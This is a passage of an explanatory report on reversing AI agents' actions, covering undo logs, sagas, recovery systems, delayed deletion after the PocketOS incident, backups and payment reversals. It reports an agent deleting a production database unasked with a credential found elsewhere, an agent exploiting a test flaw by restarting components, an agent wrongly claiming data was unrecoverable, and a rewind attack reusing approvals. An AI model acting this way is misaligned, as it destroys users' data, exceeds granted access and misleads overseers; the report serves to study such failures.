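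GoEX can hold an agent's database change in an open transaction until the user commits it or rolls it back. The database guarantees that the rollback works, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. The model can instead write an undo command, which avoids the wait but isn't guaranteed to work. Copying a whole database to test the undo would take a lot of resources, so the model creates a miniature database for the test. This is a weak check, because a model that has misunderstood the real database may make the same mistake in the action, the undo and the miniature.

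**Outside services.** GoEX can't save the earlier state of someone else's system. It looks for a known reversal in a table, and if there is none, it has the model write one. To undo sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, the delete request must specify which message to delete. GoEX records whether each reversal worked, so that the model is wrong "at most once" about a given request. Whoever makes the request that first time still has to deal with the failed reversal. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and allow only requests with a reversal they trust.

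Saving the state before every action takes a lot of storage, so Patil and colleagues propose grouping actions into commits. If an agent edits fifty files, for example, the runtime could save the folder once before the first edit. A user who dislikes one edit may then have to roll back all fifty. The user also can't undo actions after committing them, so a user who commits without reviewing them gets no benefit from the undo function.

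The open transaction is the most reliable of these methods for databases. It lets the user see the result before it takes effect for anyone else, as Gray's rule requires, so it isn't really after-the-fact review. The argument for judging results therefore doesn't show that agents should act on the live system first. A preview would often be enough. Patil and colleagues themselves suggest that outside services could offer a "dry run", which would show the user what a request will do before it is carried out.

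### Damage confinement

When an action can't be undone, GoEX relies on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account. GoEX stores the user's passwords and access keys on the user's device and releases only those that a request seems to need. It chooses them with a simple text search, so a request that mentions Slack releases the Slack key but not the bank's. The agent's code then runs in a container, a kind of sandbox discussed in a later section.

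This protection would not have prevented the mistake in Patil and colleagues' main example, in which a user asks an assistant to email their boss and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Because the request is about email, GoEX would release the email key, and after that nothing in this scheme limits who receives the message. Patil and colleagues suggest, as one form of confinement, letting the assistant read emails but not send them, but then it couldn't email the boss at all. A narrower permission, such as sending only to the boss's address, would have prevented this mistake, though not a wrong attachment.

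The paper describes a design and comes with working code, but it reports no experiments. Patil and colleagues did not test whether people catch more mistakes in results than in code. They also give no figures for how often the model-written undos succeed.

### An undo log, step by step

Suppose a shop's agent takes an order from a customer named Maria Silva but opens another Maria Silva's account. It reserves a lamp, charges £40 to the wrong woman's card, and sends her a confirmation email that includes the buyer's home address. An employee notices the mistake an hour later and rejects the whole order.

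For each action, the software that keeps the undo log does the following:

1. It records the prior state and the action it is about to take. If it waited until afterwards, a crash in between could leave a change that nobody knows how to undo.
2. It carries out the action.
3. It records the inverse, including any details that did not exist before. A refund, for example, needs the payment reference, which the card company issues only when it accepts the charge.
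4. If the reviewer rejects the work, it goes through the log from the newest entry to the oldest and runs each inverse.

| Action | Prior state | Inverse in the log | Outcome after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a lamp | 12 lamps available | Release this reservation | Restored: 12 lamps are available again |
| Charge £40 | No charge for this order | Refund this payment | Compensated: the charge and the refund both appear on the card statement |
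| Email the confirmation | No email sent | None | Neither: a stranger has the buyer's address |

The software undoes actions in reverse order because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent had created an order record and then attached the payment to it, deleting the record first could leave the software unable to find the payment it had to refund.

In this case the newest entry is the email, which has no inverse. If the software stopped there, the wrong customer would also not get their money back. It should instead report the email to a person and continue with the refund and the reservation.

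The inverse for the lamp is "release this reservation" rather than "set the number to 12", because resetting the number would overwrite any sales made in the meantime. Even so, if this had been the last lamp, another customer might have seen "sold out" and bought one elsewhere.

If the shop followed Gray's rule and held the email until the employee had reviewed the order, rejecting the order would leave only a refunded charge.

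The log also has to survive the failure. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that GoEX and several later systems keep their recovery records inside the runtime that wrote them. If the runtime's computer fails, those records may be lost along with the agent.

### Sagas

A series of actions that each have a compensating action is called a saga. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the idea in 1987 for jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, explain that a single transaction across many independent services is impractical, partly because it needs locks on the data in all of them. A saga instead splits the job into small transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which commits as soon as it is done. Each has a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ.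 If *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The system doesn't need to run *C*ⱼ, because a failed transaction aborts and leaves nothing behind. But if a reviewer rejects the job after all the steps have succeeded, the system has to start from *C*ₙ. This is usually harder, since by then other people have seen every step and some cancellation deadlines may have passed.

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM uses sagas to coordinate several agents. Their example, like Gray's, is a trip, for which the agents make five bookings in order: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne, and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, a basic saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and pays whatever fees apply. This is wasteful if another hotel in Cologne has a room. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, so it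 can replan only the affected part.

SagaLLM stores booking references, cancellation deadlines and completed actions outside the language models, because the models tend to lose track of earlier facts. Chang and Geng's March 2025 tests give some support for this choice. In one puzzle, a driver, Pat, has to collect wedding guests from an airport, and news of a traffic jam arrives at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat leaves for the airport after 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that makes this kind of mistake may also lose track of which hotel it booked.

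The tests consisted of four scheduling puzzles, and nobody made or cancelled a real booking, so they don't show how well compensation works in practice. Chang and Geng present example schedules rather than success rates. *Always-On Agents* found that even researchers who study rollback mechanisms almost never measure how well agents recover, and it found no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent.

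### STRATUS: undoing failed repairs

The best evidence that undo helps agents comes from *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems without waiting for a person. One agent detects the fault, one diagnoses it and one attempts a repair. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it.

Each attempt is a transaction of at most 20 commands. The software records the state of the system before the first command and measures the severity of the fault before and after the attempt:

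μ = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*.

Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of broken service agreements (promises to customers about performance), *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. The undo agent restores the earlier state if μ ends up higher than it was before the repair. For example, a repair that raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9 is kept, while one that raises it from 15 to 30 is undone.

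The undo log is a stack. Before each change, the software adds the old state of the affected part to the stack, and the undo agent restores these states in reverse order. STRATUS rejects destructive actions that have no undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, the software moves it to backup storage instead.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

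| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Try another without undoing the first | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than not retrying, apparently because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. Adding undo solved six more. However, the test had only thirteen problems and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably get more repairs right the first time and so need undo less often.

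STRATUS solved nine of the 18 problems in a second set. But in eight of the problems it exploited a flaw in the test by restarting the affected components, which made the artificial faults disappear. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

Chen and colleagues also prove that severity is never higher after a completed or reversed repair than it was at the start. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which is the hard part in practice. It also does not cover what happens during a repair. The intermediate states, which the paper calls "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents. If severity rises to 30 before the undo, customers may already have had an outage.

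STRATUS works under unusually good conditions for after-the-fact review. Software checks each result as soon as the repair ends, so *D*, the delay before someone discovers a mistake, is short. Only one agent may change the system at a time, so an undo is unlikely to erase another agent's work. And most of what the agents change belongs to the system they are repairing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with outside systems may need compensation, which restoring the old state does not provide. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists this kind of rollback among practices for reliable agents, and says the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

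### Restoring an agent's memory can repeat its actions

Many agent products let the user rewind an agent's conversation and working memory to an earlier point. This does not reverse the agent's actions in other systems. The rewound agent also has no record of those actions, so it may repeat them.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that sends $500 to someone called Bob:

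1. The software saves the agent's state.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and transfers the money.
3. The agent asks a service run by Bob to confirm receipt. The service returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The software restores the saved state, from before the transfer.
5. The agent transfers the money again, with a new reference number.

Banks and other services often use reference numbers to catch accidental repeats. This works for ordinary programs because they resend the same request when they retry. A language model instead writes a new request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Bob now has $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. He could also send the garbled reply on purpose to get paid again.

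Zheng and colleagues tried this with a simulated bank and an agent running on the model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore.

Rewinding can also let an agent use the same approval twice. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use code to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it received the code and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In the tests, the attack worked both times when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used codes.

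Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated emails in one and repeated card charges in another. Google warns developers in the documentation for its agent framework that a rewind cannot undo effects on outside systems.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's memory. When a restored agent makes a request, a second language model compares it with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the old reply without acting again. If it differs, for instance by sending a payment to someone else, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. They have not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another system, Crab, which also gives a restored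 agent saved replies so that it does not repeat completed actions.

### When the reply gets lost

Agents can repeat an action even without a rewind. In the shop example, suppose the card company accepts the £40 charge but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent sees only an error. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. If it gives up, the undo log has no payment reference to use for a refund.

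*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind EvoUndo, measured how agents cope with lost replies. The team simulated 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer, and ran each one with and without a lost reply, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Without a fault, the agents completed 79.2% of runs. When a reply was lost and the software just retried, they recovered in 21.5% of the cases they could otherwise complete. The retries duplicated an effect in 58.4% of all runs with a lost reply.

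Retrying was much safer when the connection failed before the service had changed anything, with recovery in 78.4% of cases. But the agent may get the same kind of error when the connection fails after a change, so it can't tell whether a retry is safe.

The best remedy was to give each request a label that lets the service recognise a repeat. Adding these labels raised recovery to only 33.2%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that checked them. When Sah and colleagues added the check to every service, recovery reached 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. The models were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the services.

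Their software computes the label from the contents of the request, so it treats two identical requests within one task as one, even if the user wanted both. If a rewound agent words its request differently, the request may get a new label, which would bring back the problem that Zheng and colleagues describe. The tests also left out saga-style compensation, so they show how to avoid a double charge but not how well an agent can correct one.

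### Is anything within a system's own control irreversible?

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) makes a stronger claim for undo: "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." Parallax is a security design that separates the model that proposes actions from the software that checks and carries them out. In Fokou's implementation, a component called Chronicle copies a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it, so the user can restore it later.

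Fokou makes an exception for effects on outside systems, such as sent emails, published messages and requests to other companies. If these are irreversible, the paper recommends human approval beforehand. The exception is large, since in the shop example it covers the charge and the email and excludes only the lamp.

The claim would also be true by definition if anything that turned out to be irreversible counted as outside the system's control. Testing it requires defining in advance what the system controls, for example the files on the user's own computer.

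Even then, the claim holds only for a limited time. By default, Chronicle limits its copies both by number, to 100, and by age, to 30 days. If it discards the oldest copies first, an agent that overwrites or deletes 20 files an hour has an undo window of

100 / 20 = 5 hours.

If this agent changes 200 files between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., an employee who arrives at 9 a.m. can restore only the last 100, although all the changes are less than a day old. The owner can raise the limit, but would need to know how many files the agent will change and have enough storage.

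Chronicle may also miss some changes. Fokou's general principle covers database writes, but the description of what Chronicle copies mentions only files and settings. Parallax checks the command that starts a script but not the script itself, so if the script deletes files, it is unclear how Chronicle would know which ones to copy beforehand. And if a file is in a shared folder that updates automatically, colleagues may receive the agent's version within seconds.

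Fokou tested how well Parallax blocks harmful actions, but not how well Chronicle reverses them. With default settings, Parallax blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The stricter settings blocked all the attacks, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

The three attacks that got through under the default settings give a rough idea of how much Chronicle could help. One deleted a temporary file, which Chronicle could restore if it had made a copy. Another sent data to a plausible-looking web address, and Chronicle can't retrieve that data. The third listed the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. This changed nothing on the computer, so there was nothing to restore, even if the agent had read a password.

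## The PocketOS database deletion and delayed deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. If someone had deleted it through the dashboard of Railway, the company's hosting provider, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within 48 hours. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, where the deletion took effect immediately.

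### What the agent did

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on X while the data was still missing, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway gave the provider's side a few days later, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It was the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.
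2. It ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
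4. It sent a single request, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's application programming interface (API), through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's software checked the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

The volume held the production data and, according to Crane, its backups too. PocketOS restored the newest other copy it could find, which was three months old. Its customers could work again, but with large gaps in their records. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The old copy also did not match other companies' systems. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from it, although the payment company Stripe was still billing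 them.

Crane says every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the broadest was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what it can do there, except for access that users grant to outside apps. Even a narrower token for managing the production system's domains might therefore have been able to delete its database.

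When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. News reports called this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but a language model wrote it after the deletion, and it may not match what led to the deletion request.

### How long the data was missing

Reports give different dates for the deletion and for the announcement of the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article, treats Saturday 25 April as the day of the deletion, but Crane posted that day that it had happened the previous afternoon, 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry also gives 24 April. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows it dated 27 April, possibly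 because of a time difference.

Two of the durations are also easy to misread. The "30 hours" in many headlines is how long the data had been missing when Crane wrote the post. If the recovery came on Sunday, the data was missing for between 30 hours and about two and a half days in total. The "30 minutes" that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, give for the restoration is counted from when the two of them got in touch.

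Crane noticed the deletion quickly and alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes. The technical work was also fast once it began. Most of the delay came in between, while PocketOS waited to learn whether Railway could recover anything.

Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, but doesn't say which copy Railway used. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab also says the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests they still existed.

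By Sunday PocketOS presumably had two databases to combine. One was complete up to Friday, and the other was three months out of date but contained whatever customers had entered over the weekend. Switching back to the Friday database would have erased the weekend's entries, just as restoring whole files erased a colleague's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

### The same deletion by two routes

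| | Dashboard | API before the incident | API after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a volume | An administrator, with a second login step if they have set one up | Any program with a sufficiently broad token | Any program with a sufficiently broad token |
| When Railway destroys the data | After 48 hours | Immediately | After 48 hours |
| Who can undo it | An administrator | Only Railway, if it has a copy | An administrator |

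The volume, the data and the provider are the same in all three columns. Whether PocketOS could reverse the deletion depended on which route the request took and how Railway had built that route. A tool registry like Waghmare and Sufi's would have had to move `volumeDelete` from one of its two most severe classes in early April to a milder one by the end of the month, although the request had not changed.

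Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer, antjanlaban, describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same call on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

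The next day, in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026), Railway's support bot told another customer, mihaelgirotto01-ai, that Railway had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups that customers set up themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the disaster backups that Abdelwahab described two weeks later. Perhaps those backups did not cover every volume, or perhaps support did not know about them. Either way, "permanent" in these replies meant that the customer could not undo the deletion, whether or not the data still existed. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and a company can't plan its reviews around a recovery that may depend on such attention.

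Railway's API and dashboard had different protections because they were built for different users. The API served scripts written by developers who had decided in advance what to delete, while the dashboard served people who might click the wrong button. Agents make unplanned decisions, as people do, but Abdelwahab notes that they tend to work through the API, which had the least protection.

On ordinary computers, too, a file deleted in the file manager usually goes to a recycle bin, but one deleted by a typed command usually does not. Coding agents work mostly by typed command. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) reports a developer's claim, from a Reddit post that is no longer online, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports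 that another agent deleted a year of lecture notes. Nobody can step in partway through a deletion as fast as the one the developer described, so any protection has to come from how the computer deletes files.

### How delayed deletion works

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, separates the order to delete something from the destruction of the data. Abdelwahab explains Railway's version in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, the software does the following:

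1. It checks that the person may make the change.
2. It writes a deletion date, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's record. The data stays on the disk.
3. It emails the administrators to tell them about the scheduled deletion.
4. It waits. If an administrator cancels, it clears the date and restores the volume.
5. If nobody cancels within 48 hours, it detaches the volume from any service that uses it and destroys the data.

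The software keeps a record of every step, so it can resume the wait after a server crash. If something goes wrong, it clears the deletion date and reports the error, which favours keeping the data.

An earlier part of the published code has a less cautious default. It deletes the volume immediately unless the request specifies a delay and includes both the user's identity and a reference to a change made in the dashboard. A request from a script could easily lack one of these. It isn't clear whether the agent's request went through this code, but a safer design would delay every deletion unless someone explicitly asked for an immediate one.

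Other providers also delay deletion, but for different lengths of time. NetApp, a maker of storage systems, keeps deleted volumes in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) page *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* gives an example in which a volume stays recoverable for seven days. AWS customers can't use a volume while it is in the bin, and Railway also freezes volumes that are awaiting deletion. Delayed deletion therefore saves the data but does not keep the service running. Even with a working undo, PocketOS would have gone offline that Friday, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have ended the outage the same afternoon.

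### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now also delays deleting a volume's backups. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the new grace period. Railway also promised to make each token's scope clearer.

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. The delay has the advantage of working even when nobody is present to confirm a deletion. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connection for AI tools, which offers agents a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. He writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent caused the damage with a token it had found elsewhere, and an agent with a safer connection could still find one.

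A 48-hour window can also end before the weekend does. If an agent deletes a little-used volume on a Friday afternoon, an administrator has to read the email by Sunday afternoon to save the data.

A customer who notices a deletion in time may still fail to undo it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer had deleted a development database by mistake and could see that Railway would destroy it on a set date in July. The customer tried to save the data by attaching the volume to another service. The command reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and the data was lost. The correct method was to follow the restoration link in the email.

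Another customer had the opposite problem. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume, getting a message that it was deleted, and then finding it still on the list. The customer thought the command had failed and tried again by several methods. An agent could easily draw the same conclusion and look for a more forceful command. As meirelon pointed out, the confusion would have been prevented by a message that the volume was queued for deletion and would be kept for 48 hours.

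### Losses that the window does not cover

Railway's delayed-deletion window protects a deleted volume, but not data deleted from a volume that remains in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings, customer list and financial records when a database command removed all the tables in a group but left the volume intact. The customer cited Railway's article about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery. The answer was that PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway protects, but that Railway could not reverse individual valid database commands without backups the customer had set up.

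That answer makes sense for delayed deletion, since Railway never received a request to delete a volume. It is less convincing for disaster backups, because a copy of the disk from the previous day would contain the tables however they were later lost. The reply doesn't explain why Railway could not use such a copy. Railway may not have had a recent one, or it may reserve them for failures of its own equipment. The customer accepted the explanation and began trying to rebuild the data from the database's internal log of changes.

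Wiping a volume is another exception. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume in May. The reply said that deleting the old volume leaves 48 hours to restore it, but wiping it does not. To a user, all three commands delete the data, so a company that wants to know whether its agent's deletions are reversible has to check each command separately.

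### Do backups already make deletion reversible?

With a good, separate backup from Friday morning, PocketOS would have lost a few hours of bookings instead of three months' worth. One could reasonably argue that its real mistake was not having a recent backup, since any well-run company keeps backups and can use them to undo a deletion whatever route the agent takes. But how much a backup can undo depends on four things.

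A backup restores the data as it was at the time of the copy. If a company backs up every *T* hours and a deletion is equally likely at any time, it loses *T*/2 hours of work on average and *T* hours at worst. With daily backups, the average loss is 12 hours.

How long Railway keeps each backup also matters, because it limits how late a mistake can be undone. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly ones for 27. Suppose an agent corrupts a price list on 1 March and someone notices on 10 March. By then, all the daily backups from before the mistake have expired, and the newest good weekly one may date from as early as 22 February. Restoring the whole database from it would discard up to 16 days of work.

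Continuous backup largely removes this problem. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes software that saves every change to the database as it happens, so staff can restore it to a chosen moment, such as the minute before someone dropped a table. They can go back roughly four weeks with Postgres, the type of database docrocket-mad used. The software also builds the restored database beside the current one, so they can copy back only what is missing and keep later work. But the customer has to switch the feature on before the mistake.

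Backups should be kept separate from the original data, because a copy is no use if the same action destroys both. Railway's announcement of its backup feature, *Volume Backups*, said that backups would not help a customer who deleted the volume. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still says that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. It suggests storing those copies in a storage bucket, which the customer can create in the same project. That seems unwise, because an agent with a token as broad as the one at PocketOS could probably delete the bucket too.

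The strictest way to separate backups from live data is to keep them with another company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund whose data Google deleted by mistake. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but these did not protect it, and it recovered its data from a third-party backup. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, so a customer's provider can also lose access to its own systems.

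Railway warns in its guide that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". It recommends regularly restoring a copy into a spare database, comparing it with the live one, and recording how long the restoration took and how old the copy was. A company that does this knows roughly how much work it would lose and how long it would be offline in a real restoration.

Sometimes staff can recreate lost work only by doing it again. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a claim in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent had wiped the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this, and Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement.

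The case is therefore poor evidence about agents, but it shows what happens when a backup fails. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November into 2027. According to *Aftonbladet*, as cited in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), the deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work, a loss that the new edit compensates for but does not reverse.

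Even a complete and recent copy can take a long time to restore. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent deleted the live database of a course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the software to treat the live system as safe to remove. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that AWS support found a copy at about 12:30 a.m. on 27 February. The database was fully restored at about 10 p.m., more than 21 hours later. Like PocketOS, Grigorev depended on a copy that only the provider could reach. He had paid for a higher level of support to get an answer sooner, and afterwards he set up his own backups and protection against deletion.

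People may also give up on data that could be recovered. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data himself. Anyone reviewing a deletion should check the provider's documentation and ask its support staff before accepting an agent's claim that the data is gone.

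### The costs of keeping deleted data

Storage is usually a small part of the cost. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for the storage it uses for continuous backup, and estimates that a steadily used database adds a few gigabytes of changes a day. At 3 gigabytes a day, four weeks of changes come to 84 gigabytes, or about $1.26 a month. Full copies and data transfer cost extra, and a large company will pay far more. But for a firm like PocketOS, the total is far less than the cost of losing a weekend of bookings.

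Retained data can also block new deployments. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer had deleted a service and wanted to install it again, but the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The customer asked for a way to force the deletion. If a provider offers one, an agent that hits the same limit may use it, and the deletion is then irreversible again.

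The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. A 48-hour wait is unlikely to cause difficulty, but keeping backups for three months might. Restoring an old backup can also bring back records that a company had already erased on request, so the company needs a way to erase them again. And if someone has uploaded passwords or medical records to the wrong place, the company may want them deleted within minutes. Providers therefore have a good reason to allow immediate deletion, but they can require a separate permission that a token for managing web domains does not include.

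## Payments: reversals, holds and final settlement

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $500 deposit to Rosa's Kitchen, which is catering a party, and the agent pays Rosa's Kitchens, a kitchen installer, by mistake. The user's chances of getting the money back depend heavily on how the agent paid.

A payment settles when the money has moved between the institutions that handle it. Settlement is final when the payment system's rules no longer let anyone take the money back without the recipient's consent. The table shows four routes for the $500. The second row describes a transfer the payer orders through ACH, the US network for ordinary bank transfers.

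| Route | Who can reverse it | For how long | Grounds | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The seller, or the card issuer after a dispute | Usually up to 7 days before the seller claims the money, then up to about 120 days for a dispute | None needed if the seller agrees, otherwise a listed ground such as non-delivery | The seller if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the user |
| ACH transfer | The payer, through their bank | 5 banking days | Wrong recipient, wrong amount or duplicate | The payer, if the recipient's account is empty |
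| Instant payment | Only the recipient | No right to reverse | The recipient's consent | The payer, except in some cases of fraud |
| Blockchain transfer | Only the recipient | No right to reverse | The recipient's consent | The payer |

### Paying by card

A card payment has two main steps. The card issuer first reserves the amount, say $500, from the user's money or credit (authorization), and the seller then claims it (capture). *Place a hold on a payment method*, by the payment processor Stripe, gives the example of a hotel that authorizes the full amount before a guest arrives and captures it at checkout. Stripe lists a seven-day limit for capturing most online card payments. If the seller hasn't captured the money by then, the issuer releases it.

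If the cupboard firm spots the mistake before capture, it can cancel the authorization and the user never pays. After capture, it can send a refund. Many online sellers capture immediately, so a refund may be the user's only option.

If the firm refuses, the user can ask the card issuer for a chargeback. The issuer takes the money back from the seller's bank, and Visa explains that the bank usually takes it from the seller. According to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*, Visa allows 120 days for disputes about duplicate charges, wrong amounts and undelivered goods, and 75 days for problems with the authorization. Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes* lists a limit of 120 days from the transaction for a Mastercard payment that the cardholder did not authorize.

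The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives credit card users a separate right to dispute "billing errors". The user's written notice must reach the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. If the agent pays on 3 March and the statement goes out on 31 March, the notice must arrive by 30 May, 88 days after the payment. The issuer then has two full billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the user can withhold the $500, and the issuer may not report it as overdue. Once the time for resolving the dispute ends, the issuer can't take back a credit it has given the user, even if new evidence shows there was no error.

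A user who checks card statements once a month would therefore be in time, but an agent's honest mistake may not count as a billing error. A billing error can be a charge by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The user gave the agent the card, so the issuer can argue that the agent had authority, even if it paid the wrong firm. The CFPB leaves that question to state and other applicable law. A billing error can also be a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. That seems to fit better, since the cupboard firm won't provide the catering, but the firm could reply that it never agreed to. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky".

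The user would have a weaker case if the agent had paid the right caterer for the wrong menu, because the caterer would have delivered what the agent ordered. The user would then depend on the caterer's cancellation policy for a refund.

The issuer's usual checks may not help either. The CFPB suggests comparing a disputed purchase with the customer's past purchases and looking at where the seller delivered it. An agent that shops at the user's usual stores and sends everything to the user's home will pass both checks, even if the user didn't want the goods.

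### Bank transfers and instant payments

The time limit for undoing a bank transfer depends on which side started it. The user can push money to the caterer, or the caterer can pull it from the user's account with the user's permission. A pulled payment relies on the caterer's claim to have permission, so ACH rules let a consumer's bank return an unauthorised one for about 60 days. The rules are stricter for a pushed payment, because it comes from the account holder. The payer can ask for a reversal within five banking days if the payment went to the wrong recipient, was for the wrong amount or was a duplicate, but not because they changed their mind about the purchase.

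Our $500 payment went to the wrong recipient, so it qualifies for reversal. If the agent paid on a Monday, the user has until the following Monday to reverse it, assuming there is no bank holiday. But the reversal withdraws the money from the cupboard firm's account, so it fails if the account is empty.

US consumers can also report electronic transfer errors to their bank, which may provisionally credit the disputed amount while it investigates. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* explains that if the bank finds no error, it can take the money back after telling the customer. If the bank sent $500 to the account the agent specified, it will probably find that it made no error.

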